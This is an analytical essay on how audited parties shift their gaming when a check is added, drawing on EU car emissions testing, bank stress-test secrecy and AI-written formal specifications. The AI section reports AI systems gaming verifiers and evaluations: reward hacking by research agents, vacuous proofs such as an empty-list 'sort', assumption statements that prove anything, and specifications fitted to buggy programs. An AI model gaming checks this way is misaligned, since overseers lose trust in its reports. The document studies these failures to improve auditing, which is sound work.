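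Over-declaring alone removes a quarter of the required cut, and the two methods together remove more than half. Transport & Environment rounds the inflated starting value to 110 g/km and puts the loss at 57%. The 4.5% comes from the JRC's data, but much less evidence supports the 5% for the set-up of test cars, so the second row is a safer estimate than the third.

The same inflation of the starting value does less damage to an ambitious percentage target than to a modest one. A 30% cut from 110 g/km gives 77 g/km, which loses only 23% of the intended reduction.

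### The carmakers' denials

Müller (2018) reports in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* that the manufacturers rejected the accusation. Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase and pointed out that independent institutions ran its tests. PSA, which made Peugeot and Citroën cars, said there was no cheating at the group. The German carmakers' association, VDA, said reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive, since its members were doing all they could to reach 95 g/km by 2021. That argument is weak for 2020, when compliance depended on the NEDC figure.

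Higher official emissions do have a cost, because buyers may pay more tax on the car. A carmaker that inflated its figures alone would lose sales to its rivals. Transport & Environment concluded that the scheme could only work if all the carmakers colluded, and asked the Commission to investigate. But the formula for the years 2021 to 2024 gave each of them a reason to act alone:

WLTP target = NEDC target for 2020 × (carmaker's average WLTP value in 2020 / its average NEDC value in 2020)

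The formula also adjusts for changes in the weight of the cars. A carmaker that raised its WLTP values by 5% raised its own target by 5%, whatever its competitors did. Collusion would have mattered more for targets from 2025 on, because they start from an industry-wide average. A carmaker with a tenth of the market would raise that average by only about 0.5% if it inflated its own values by 5%.

Carmakers also have an innocent reason to declare a high value. Inspectors later test cars from the production line, and a carmaker that leaves no margin risks failing. Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, found an average excess of about 4% in 166 groups of similar vehicles. Manufacturers' averages ranged from about 2% to 7%. The sample covered only eight manufacturers, and three of them supplied 85% of the cases.

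### The amended rule and the 2020 figures

In 2019, the EU changed the basis of the 2025 and 2030 targets from declared to measured values. Carmakers had to submit the measured value of every car registered in 2020. But the targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, so carmakers still benefited from declaring higher values than they had measured.

Carmakers also continued to declare values above the measured ones. Suarez and colleagues compared the two for more than 11 million cars and found that declared values in 2020 were 4.8% higher on average. The gap averaged less than 2% for Hyundai and Kia, but more than 6% for Seat and Ford's main European company. They all faced the same production tests, so a safety margin is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

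The amendment made the 2025 target stricter. Based on measured values, the industry-wide starting point is 110.1 g/km and the 2025 target is 93.6 g/km. Based on declared values, the target would have been about 98 g/km. The difference of roughly 4 g/km is worth about €400 per car in avoided penalties to a carmaker that would otherwise miss its target.

Here a check did close one route, so gaming could have shifted to another. Measured values depend on how the test car is prepared, and a carmaker that could no longer gain from over-declaring might prepare its cars to emit more. But the theory of the insured nuclear operator suggests that the check gave carmakers no new reason to manipulate the test itself, because each extra gram in the starting value brought much the same benefit whether or not they could over-declare. The measured values are also corrected for energy flowing into or out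 of the battery, which should undo much of the gain from starting with a depleted one, but the listed corrections do not cover a disabled start-stop system.

Carmakers may have shifted their gaming, but nobody has measured how they prepared their test cars before and after the amendment. The ratio of measured WLTP to NEDC emissions averaged 1.157 in 2020, but it was 1.22 for Toyota. A high ratio could come from the way a carmaker prepared its test cars or from the technology in them. Chatzipanagi and colleagues mention another possible method of gaming, testing only the version of a model that uses the most energy and applying its value to all the others. About 18% of the vehicle groups they examined were approved this way. But Suarez and colleagues found that carmakers that tested only this version mostly had low ratios, so the practice is unlikely to be a sign of a general scheme.

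### Fuel meters in the car

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel. The European Environment Agency collects the readings so that the Commission can check whether WLTP values still represent real driving. This is an outcome check, because it compares a prediction with what later happened.

The first results covered cars registered in 2021. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more. Both figures are far below the gap of almost 40% under the NEDC, although researchers measured the older gap from different sources. Cold weather, heavy loads and fast driving all raise emissions whatever the carmaker does, so a gap of 20% is not a measure of gaming.

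A widening gap is more suspicious than a stable one. The ICCT compared official emissions figures with German drivers' fuel records and found that the gap grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). This could be displacement, with carmakers gradually learning to use the remaining ways to understate emissions after the WLTP removed the easiest ones.

The end of over-declaring is a simpler explanation for much of the increase. In 2018 carmakers benefited from a high WLTP value, and declared values were about 4.5% above measured ones. With only the required 1% margin, the gap in 2018 would have been about 12% instead of 8%. From 2021 a high value counted against carmakers, so they had a reason to stop inflating it. If they did stop, that accounts for about 60% of the increase. Over-declaring would also have made the new test look more accurate in its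 first years than it was. The remaining 2 percentage points could reflect displacement, but changes in the kinds of cars sold or in how people drive could also produce a difference of that size.

### The assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs low. Laboratory tests can measure its emissions in each mode, but no laboratory test can establish how often the owner will plug it in. The EU therefore assumes a share of driving in battery mode, called the utility factor:

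official CO2 = U × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO2 in engine mode)

The utility factor, U, is a modelling assumption about how much people drive in battery mode. In LeRaffl's example, a car emits almost nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode. With the same laboratory results, the car's official figure is 40 g/km if U is 75% and 120 g/km if U is 25%.

Fuel meters have shown that the assumed share of electric driving was too optimistic. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, put the real share at 27% to 31%. Plug-in hybrids used an average of 5.9 litres of fuel per 100 km, about four times the official value and not far below the 7 litres of an ordinary new car. By September 2026, Transport & Environment was reporting that average emissions were six times the official value and that the gap had grown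 every year since 2021. A car that emits 145 g/km on the road can count as 24 g/km towards the carmaker's target, according to TNW's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

If plug-in hybrids had the same gap of about 20% as other cars, that car would count as about 121 g/km. Plug-in hybrids made up roughly a tenth of EU sales in the first half of 2026. At that share, counting each one as 24 g/km instead of 121 lowers the fleet average by almost 10 g/km, more than twice what over-declaring would have added to the 2025 target.

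The wrong utility factor explains only part of the gap. The German research institute Öko-Institut (2025) found that plug-in hybrids emitted about 64 g/km on average in battery mode, because their engines still burn some fuel. Even a car whose owner always charged it would therefore emit well over twice the official 24 g/km. If a regulator corrected only the share of electric driving, its estimate of emissions in battery mode would still be too low.

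Carmakers did not choose the utility factor, which is the assumed share of electric driving, just as banks did not choose the correlation between borrowers in the Basel formula. But carmakers could choose how many plug-in hybrids to sell, and they could raise the factor by fitting a larger battery, because it increases with a car's electric range. A longer range lowers the official emissions figure even if the owner rarely plugs the car in. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, said in June 2026 that newer models were emitting more on the road, as newmobility.news (2026) reports. Pension funds similarly changed what the model described when they bought riskier assets to support a high expected return.

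Any growth in plug-in hybrids after 2017 would be poor evidence that the WLTP led carmakers to shift their gaming. The EU's 95 g/km target took effect in 2020, and for three years the EU gave extra weight to cars with official emissions below 50 g/km, counting each as two cars in 2020. Both policies would have encouraged carmakers to sell plug-in hybrids even under the old test.

### A correction and a proposed freeze

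Hoarau explains in *Closing the Emission Gap* that the EU planned to lower the utility factor in two steps without changing the fleet targets. The first took effect in 2025 for newly approved models and in 2026 for all new cars. The second was due to apply to newly approved models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars about a year later. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, judged the first step still too optimistic and the second about right, while Öko-Institut wanted to go further.

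The car industry asked the Commission to cancel the second step. In a March 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), it said Europe needed a "technology-neutral approach". On 28 November, one day before the correction was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. According to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. From 2030, the Commission would update the factor regularly with on-road data.

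National representatives were due to vote on the freeze on 8 December 2026, and member states and the European Parliament could still object. The United States has already postponed a similar correction from 2027 to 2031, according to InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*.

An industry that cannot choose an assumption can still lobby the regulator that sets it. An audit of carmakers' test results would not detect this lobbying. It differs from displacement because it aims to prevent a check, while displacement aims to regain the advantage a check has removed.

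If the freeze takes effect, the 80 km threshold will allow a cleaner test of how carmakers respond. Newly approved models with a shorter range would get the stricter factor, while those just above the threshold would keep the generous one. Carmakers would have a strong reason to raise a model's range from 75 km to 80 km, and fuel meter data would show whether owners of those cars drove any further on electricity.

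## Would an AI that writes world models shift its gaming in the same way?

An AI system that writes world models could come to game an audit if its developer trained it on the auditor's approval, if an operator resubmitted its drafts until one passed, or if it had aims of its own that a favourable world model would serve. The nearest evidence comes from AI-written specifications for computer programs, many of which contain errors that let faulty programs pass. But the research so far does not show these errors moving to unchecked assumptions after someone adds a check.

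### Selection without intent

Suppose an AI system drafts safety models of a plant, and the operator submits one draft after another until the estimated risk is low enough to pass. In 60% of the drafts, all the assumptions are sound. Another 20% wrongly assume that failures are independent, and the other 20% cover too short a time span. Both flaws lower the estimated risk, so a flawed draft passes 90% of the time and a sound one only 30%. Out of every 100 drafts, 18 of each of the three kinds pass, so each kind makes up a third of the accepted models.

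Then the auditor starts checking independence and rejects every draft that gets it wrong. Sound drafts and drafts with a short time span still produce 18 passes each, so each kind now makes up half of the accepted models. The operator has to submit about 2.8 drafts per accepted model instead of 1.9. The share of accepted models that get independence wrong falls by 33 percentage points, and the share with a short time span rises by 17, a displacement rate of 50%. The AI system does not know about the check, and its drafts do not change. If the operator could submit only one draft for each plant, the number of accepted models with a short time span would stay the same.

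Training on the accepted drafts repeats the selection. The last two rows of the table assume that a retrained system produces the same mix of drafts as its training data.

| | Sound | False independence | Short time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted, no check | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Accepted, independence checked | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepted after retraining, no check | 14% | 43% | 43% |
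| Accepted after retraining, independence checked | 25% | 0% | 75% |

The check still helps after retraining, since 25% of accepted models are sound instead of 14%. But the displacement rate has risen to 75%.

Developers already use a checker's approval to train AI systems. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write programs together with formal specifications and proofs. They kept the programs that a verifier accepted and trained the next version of the system on them, eventually producing 6.9 million verified programs. Their aim was to teach a small, cheap AI system to write proofs, so the paper is an example of the training method, not of gaming. However, a vague specification is usually easier to prove than a precise one, so a filter that checks only the proof favors vague specifications.

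Selection can produce gaming without a motive, but an AI system may have one. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI research agents sometimes game the evaluation of their work without being asked to.

Unchecked assumptions could also suffer from simple neglect if the system has limited computing time, as in Wang and Huang's model of limited effort.

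### An AI author compared with a bank

A bank searches slowly for favourable assumptions because its supervisor has to approve each model. An operator using AI may be able to search faster. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) reports AI fees of about $2 for each machine-checked proof about the design of a computer system. If testing a variant of a world model cost the same, an operator could try a thousand variants for $2,000. An auditor who takes a week over each submission would slow this down, unless the operator can run a copy of the audit privately and submit only the variant that passes.

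Banks learn what supervisors check from rulebooks and from supervisors' questions. An AI system may be able to read the checking program itself. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents write specifications, the agents could inspect the source code of the program that graded them. Knowledge of the checks is premise 4 of the displacement claim, but the plant example shows that repeated submission can lead to displacement without it.

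Reputation restrains some companies. One actuary's pension clients, for example, kept their discount rates moderate because they feared standing out. An AI system has no customers or career to lose, although its developer does. Many operators may use the same system, so a bias in its assumptions could appear in all their models at once. That is dangerous, but an auditor who compares the models would have a better chance of noticing the bias.

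Legal liability influences people who expect to bear the consequences, so a fine can influence an AI author only if it leads the developer or the operator to act differently. They might test the system more carefully, or they might let it choose the assumptions so that nobody can show they meant to mislead. Repeated submission can select a favourable assumption that no person chose, which would make a law that requires proof of intent hard to apply.

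The biggest difference in the auditor's favour is that developers can rerun and retrain an AI system. Nobody can give the same bank the same loans twice with different incentives, but a developer can give identical copies of an AI system the same task thousands of times. If the copies are biased, the developer can retrain the system, but retraining on the audit's findings alone would be another round of selection and would leave the bias in the unchecked classes.

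An AI author is therefore likely to shift its gaming to unchecked assumptions more readily than a bank wherever resubmitting a model takes little effort and nobody limits it. It should also be much easier to find out whether an AI does this than whether a bank does.

### Preconditions, postconditions and assumption statements

A program's formal specification is a small-scale version of the problem, because the value of a proof also depends on the choices made in the specification. The precondition states which inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. A verifier then tries to prove that every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

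Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a program meant to return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is not there.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Excludes lists with repeated numbers, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on those lists can pass |
| Precondition too broad | Includes unsorted lists, such as 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail |
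| Postcondition too loose | Accepts the position of any 20 in the first list, not only the first one | A wrong program can pass |
| Postcondition too strict | Does not allow the answer −1 | A correct program may fail |

An author who wants a program to pass benefits from narrow preconditions and loose postconditions. In a world model, a narrow precondition resembles an assumption about starting conditions or a bound on disturbances, because it excludes situations where the system might fail. A postcondition is more like the safety specification.

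A program can also include assumption statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Engineers need them for facts about hardware or outside software that the verifier cannot examine. But anything follows from a false statement, so an AI system that slips in the assumption "false" can make the verifier accept any program.

### Rejecting newly added assumptions

Strelbytska and colleagues built a system to prevent this. They took designs that engineers had written in TLA+, a language for describing how systems such as databases change over time, and translated them for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. AI agents then had to prove properties of the designs. An automatic check compares each proof with the original task before accepting it, so the agent can add proof steps but cannot alter the design or the property. Another check rejects any new statement that the verifier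 would accept without proof, even if the agent has hidden it behind a different name. The checks run under a separate computer account so that the agent cannot approve its own work.

These checks stop an agent from adding assumptions to a task, but they cannot detect a weakness that was in the task from the start. One design was a protocol for a group of computers to elect a leader, and the property to prove was that two computers never lead at the same time. An AI agent first claimed that the property was false and gave a sequence of steps that ended with two leaders. A second agent, the reviewer, found that the first of those steps could never happen. The design required the set of messages in the network to have two different values at once, so in a group of two or more, no computer could even become a candidate.

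The first agent then gave a valid proof that there are never two leaders, which is true because there is never an election. The proof needed no new assumption, and there was nothing for the automatic checks to reject. The reviewing agent noticed the problem because it traced what the design could do. An auditor could also have found it by requiring proof that the group eventually elects a leader, which it cannot do under this design with three or more computers.

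Comparing a proof with the original task works because someone other than the agent wrote the task. When an AI system writes the world model, it also writes the task, so every assumption in the model is new, and an auditor who rejected all new assumptions would have no model left. Strelbytska and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Some properties cannot be proved without extra assumptions, and they report that it remains hard to decide which ones are fair.

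They also tried two ways of translating the designs. AI agents judged 13,608 properties to be provable, but 1,235 of the resulting tasks, or 9%, were trivial or vacuous. A translation program with fixed rules produced 145 such tasks out of 6,070, or 2.4%. The comparison is rough because the program could not translate many of the designs that the agents could. Trivial tasks are easy to detect because the verifier accepts an empty proof for them. A task that has lost only part of its meaning is harder to detect because it still needs a real proof.

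### An empty list that counts as sorted

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked AI systems to write programs and prove that they met given specifications. One task, from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, was supposed to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification makes two demands:

1. A number x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and appears once in the output.
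2. The output is in ascending order.

An AI system wrote a program that returns an empty list for every input, and proved that the program met the specification. For the input 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123, the right answer is 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123.

To see why the proof works, take x = 5. The statement "5 is in the output" is false because the output is empty. The statement "5 is in the input and appears once in the output" is false for the same reason. The first demand requires only that the two statements agree, so it is met for 5 and, by the same reasoning, for every other number. The empty list also meets the second demand, since it has no numbers out of order.

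The specification mistakenly makes the rule against duplicates part of the test for whether a number belongs in the output, so a program can drop any number and still pass. The input has six distinct values, and any selection of them in ascending order satisfies the specification, so 64 outputs pass and 63 of them are wrong. Stating the rules separately fixes this: a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input, and no number appears in the output twice. The empty list then fails because 5 is in the input but not in the output.

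A check for newly added assumptions would have found nothing wrong here, because the AI system did not change the specification and gave a valid proof. Running the program once on the sample list, which the task file includes as a test, would have exposed the error.

The case is weak evidence that AI systems game specifications deliberately. The faulty specification came from the earlier benchmark, and the AI system wrote only the program and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues also generally withheld the plain-language description of each task, so the system may simply have found the shortest program that met the specification. The case does show that a small flaw can make a specification meaningless while it still looks reasonable. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were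 poor translations.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications that AI agents wrote themselves. They gave the agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked them to turn each description into a precondition and a postcondition. The researchers then checked each specification against concrete cases. A faithful specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs, so the tests covered mistakes that people really make.

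The agents could see three sample cases that their specification should accept, but none that it should reject.

| AI system | Passed every "should accept" case | Passed every case | Share of the first group that accepted something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |

This resembles an audit that checks one class of assumption but not another, and GPT-5.3-Codex often made the errors that went unchecked. But the agents gained nothing from a loose specification, because they did not have to prove that any program met it. There was also no comparison group that saw samples of the other kind, so the errors may have been just as common without the samples.

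GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain most of the failures. Having an AI system check the specifications is not a reliable safeguard either. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones, or 26%. A different AI system might do better, since it would be less likely to share the misunderstandings of the system that wrote them.

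An AI author may also adapt a specification to fit the system being checked. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems a programming task in ordinary language and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. The systems had to write a specification for checking the program against the task. For the 903 wrong programs, a faithful specification should have made the verifier reject the program. Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that was well formed and classed as faithful.

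Of the 1,730 well-formed specifications for wrong programs, 185, or 11%, let the program pass. In 74 of these cases, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, it described the program's faulty behaviour as if that were the requirement. The equivalent in a safety case would be an AI system that observes what a plant does and writes a specification that allows it. These counts are approximate, because the automatic classification method agreed only moderately with human reviewers and left 29% of the well-formed specifications unclassified.

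Keeping only the specifications that the verifier accepts could make this worse. On correct programs, the verifier accepted 23% of the specifications that AI systems wrote from the program alone, 18% of those they wrote from the program and the task, and 9% of those they wrote from the task and only the program's inputs and output type. Copying the program's behaviour is the easiest way to get a proof, so an operator who keeps the specifications that pass will tend to keep those that contain the least information about what the program was supposed to do.

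Wang, Chen and colleagues let the AI systems think about the task and then repeatedly revise their specifications using feedback from the verifier and an AI judge. The share of wrong programs that received a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%, but weak and misled specifications did not consistently become rarer, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it.

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java programs that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by AI systems. They found that 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the output. In 5.6%, the AI system had changed the program. Under two of the prompting methods, about a third of the accepted specifications lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% under another method. Because the rate varied so much with the instructions, the missing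 postconditions look more like carelessness than strategy.

Misu and colleagues then gave AI agents separate scores for preconditions and postconditions that were too strict or too loose. With this feedback, all three agents wrote good specifications for more tasks, including on test cases they had not seen. This is evidence against the view that every new check just moves the problem. But the unseen cases measured the same four kinds of error as the feedback, so they could not have detected a shift to a fifth kind.

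These studies show errors by AI systems and gaps in specifications, but not displacement. Most gave the AI system little reason to prefer a favourable error to an unfavourable one.

### An experiment to measure displacement

Researchers could test for displacement directly by building a few hundred simulated plants where they know the true answer in every assumption class. For each plant, an AI system would receive incomplete records that leave several defensible choices in each class. It would then write a world model of the plant, which would pass if its estimated risk was below a set limit.

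The researchers would draw an audit list at random for each attempt. Some lists would be empty, and others would contain one or more classes of assumptions. The auditor would compare the listed assumptions with the true answers and reject a model that departs too far from them. Identical copies of the AI system would work on the same plants under different lists, so only the list or chance could explain a difference in the unlisted classes. Random assignment would also rule out trends and economic shocks, which the pension and bank studies had to rule out in other ways.

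The researchers would measure the bias in a class of assumptions by replacing the system's assumption with the true one and seeing how much the estimated risk changes, because classes differ greatly in their effect, as independence and failure rates did for the two valves. They would also need copies of the system rewarded for accuracy instead of for passing, to show how much of the bias is honest error.

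Suppose a pump fails once in 10,000 hours on average and has to run for 72 hours after an accident, so its true probability of failure in that time is about 0.72%. With no audit, the AI system halves the failure rate and assumes the pump has to run for only 48 hours, which understates the risk by a factor of 3. An audit of failure rates forces it to use the true rate.

| Response to the audit | Hours assumed | Estimated probability | Displacement rate |
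|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 24 | 0.24% | 100% |
| Partial displacement | 36 | 0.36% | 42% |
| No displacement | 48 | 0.48% | 0% |
| Negative displacement | 72 | 0.72% | −58% |

Errors in the two assumptions multiply, so the displacement rate uses logarithms:

displacement rate = log(hours assumed before / hours assumed after) / log(factor removed by the audit)

The audit removes a factor of 2. If the system then cuts the time span from 48 hours to 24, it restores that factor, and the estimate is as misleading as before.

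The experiment could also separate the possible causes. Only some copies of the AI would know the audit list, and only some would be allowed more than one submission, up to a limit of twenty. Another group would be trained on the models that had passed. If copies that know the list shift their assumptions in a single submission, they are responding to what they know about the audit. If the shift appears only with repeated attempts by copies that do not know the list, selection or learning from rejections is the more likely cause. To distinguish selection from learning, the researchers could hide the results of earlier attempts from some copies.

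The experiment's main weakness is that simulated plants are simpler than real ones, and an AI system that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. The result would also apply only to the AI systems tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as new ones appear.

A version that takes less work could use the tests Agarwal and colleagues built. Their hidden cases cover preconditions and postconditions that are too broad or too narrow, and so far every agent has seen samples of the cases a specification should accept. Researchers could choose the kind of sample at random and add a reward for specifications that a given program can meet. They could then test whether agents that see examples of wrong outputs write stricter postconditions and compensate with narrower preconditions.

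## Do secret or random checks prevent the shift?

An author can shift its gaming more easily if it knows what the auditor will examine. Employers in 1993 knew that the SEC was watching discount rates, and some of them lowered their assumed pay growth instead. An auditor could make such a shift harder by withholding some information:

- which assumption classes it will check
- when it will check them
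- what model it will use to judge the result

Secrecy and randomness are different remedies. A model's author may discover a secret list of checks before submitting the model, but cannot do so if the auditor draws the list at random after submission.

### Hiding the auditor's model

The US Federal Reserve writes its own models for stress-testing large banks, whereas European tests use the banks' own models. American banks therefore cannot bias the assumptions behind the official result, but they can choose which loans and other assets to hold. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". This resembles displacement, but the bank shifts its actual risks rather than its assumptions.

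Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether a regulator should reveal its model before the test. In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank would like to hold the risky asset whatever its value, but society benefits only if the value is high enough. The bank passes if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, c. It therefore chooses the risky asset only if

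p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance of passing and u is the bank's gain from holding the asset.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows which risky assets will pass and takes all of them, including those it knows to be bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to judge an asset's chances from its quality. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so the bank has a reason to avoid them.

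Suppose a bank can make 100 good loans and 100 bad ones. Society gains 1 from each good loan and loses 1 from each bad one, while the bank gains 1 from any loan that passes. The regulator's model grades the loans, with these invented results:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Bad loans | 15% | 15% | 30% | 40% |

The outcome depends on what the regulator reveals, where it sets the pass mark and how much a failed loan costs the bank.

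| Cost of a failed loan | What the regulator reveals | Pass mark | Good loans that pass | Bad loans that pass | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Every grade | B | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | Nothing | B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | Nothing | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Nothing | C | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | B | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | Only whether the grade is A | B | 80 | 15 | 65 |

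When a loan that fails the test costs the bank 1, secrecy works well, because a 30% chance of passing is too low to make a bad loan worthwhile. When it costs 5, the bank needs at least an 83% chance of passing, so it avoids even good loans, which pass 80% of the time. The regulator can solve this by lowering the pass mark to C. Leitner and Williams prove that a secret test is better than a published one if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

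Partial disclosure can be better still when failure costs the bank little. If failure costs 0.25, the bank makes any loan with at least a 20% chance of passing, so a secret test with a pass mark of B does not deter bad loans. Raising the mark to A deters them but rejects half of the good loans. The regulator does better by keeping the mark at B and revealing only whether a loan has an A. A bad loan without an A has an 18% chance of passing, so the bank avoids it, but it makes all 15 bad loans that get an A.

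Secrecy also requires the regulator to reject loans it would prefer to accept. With a pass mark of C and a failure cost of 5, the bank makes only good loans, so the five loans that fail are all good. If the regulator passed them, the bank would have less reason to avoid bad loans in future. Secrecy is less useful when one pass mark has to suit very different banks. The mark of C that encourages a cautious bank to lend would let a bank with a failure cost of 1 profit from bad loans, which then pass 60% of the time. Leitner and Williams find that if banks differ enough, full publication is better than full secrecy.

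### The Fed decides to publish

The Fed at first described its models only in broad terms, and later published some equations and examples. In December 2024, business groups representing large banks sued it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, the groups argued that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to consult the public before imposing binding rules. The Fed's models help determine how much capital each large bank must hold, so the banks had a serious argument that they were entitled to comment on the models.

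In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year. The public could also comment on each year's scenarios, and on important changes to the models before they took effect (Federal Reserve staff memo, 2025). The Fed finalised the reform on 30 September 2026, with six governors in favour and one against (Federal Reserve voting record, 2026).

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed's stress tests were opaque, that results varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports. She also argued that public comment would make the tests more reliable. Outsiders may well find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed, and a secret model can contain poor assumptions just as a bank's can.

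Her complaint about volatility is a weaker argument for publication, because the Fed could have averaged each bank's results without publishing its models. It will also do this averaging, over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects the reforms to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If one year's result were independent of the next, averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change.

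Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, had predicted overly optimistic test results in his dissent from the original proposal, partly because banks would game the published models and partly because the Fed would choose less conservative ones (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). He also warned that the test would become an "ossified exercise". That would make gaming easier, because banks have more time to exploit a model that rarely changes.

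In February 2026, the Fed decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until it had considered public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saw early signs of stagnation in this decision and objected that the buffers would reflect outdated risks. The Fed still tested 32 banks that year, but the results did not change their requirements. A one-year delay while the Fed introduces a new procedure is weak evidence of permanent stagnation. The proposed procedure would also let the Fed make small changes without asking for comments first. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a change would count as material, and therefore require comments, if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

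The proposal would also move the date of the balance sheet that the Fed tests from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed would publish its proposed scenarios by 15 October, so a bank could no longer rearrange its assets for that year's scenario after seeing it. But it could still arrange them in advance to suit the models, which change less from year to year. Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair for supervision, acknowledged this risk in 2018, when the Fed was considering a smaller increase in transparency. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that he thought supervisors could guard against it by monitoring banks' portfolios. Examiners would then have to recognise risks that the Fed's own model understates.

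Nobody yet knows how much banks will game the published models. The first test that uses models revised after public comment and affects capital requirements is due in 2027. Researchers could compare large banks with smaller banks that do not take the test, to see whether the large banks then add more assets whose losses the models underpredict. The data would have to start before October 2025, when the Fed asked for comments on the models.

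### A published model that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance a large share of American mortgages, had a published stress test long before the banks did. A 1992 law required their regulator to write rules detailed enough for an outsider to run the test, and the regulator issued them in 2001. In September 2008, the government had to take control of both companies.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force. Its scenario also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both problems led the test to underpredict mortgage losses.

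This supports Barr's warning about stagnation more than his warning about gaming, because an outdated model can miss losses even if nobody exploits it. Publication also did not ensure that outside scrutiny led to corrections. But the regulator could have proposed an update and did not, so publication may have been only part of the reason the model stayed outdated. The Fed's new procedure at least includes an annual review, which gives critics a chance to object to an outdated model.

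### Hiding the date

An auditor can publish its model and still keep the dates of its checks secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that sends an auditor 12 reports, one every six months. Each report contains a single figure between 0 and 1, and the auditor checks four reports chosen at random. If the firm knows which four, it gives the true figure in those and adds 0.05 to the figure in the other eight, so the auditor never finds a discrepancy.

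Keeping the dates secret ended this perfect record. Burnat and Davidson tried two strategies for a firm that does not know the schedule. When the firm exaggerated every report, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, on average 1.3 reports after the first. When the firm guessed the four dates and exaggerated only the remaining reports, the auditor still caught it in every run, after 2.1 reports on average. To escape, the firm would have had to guess all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

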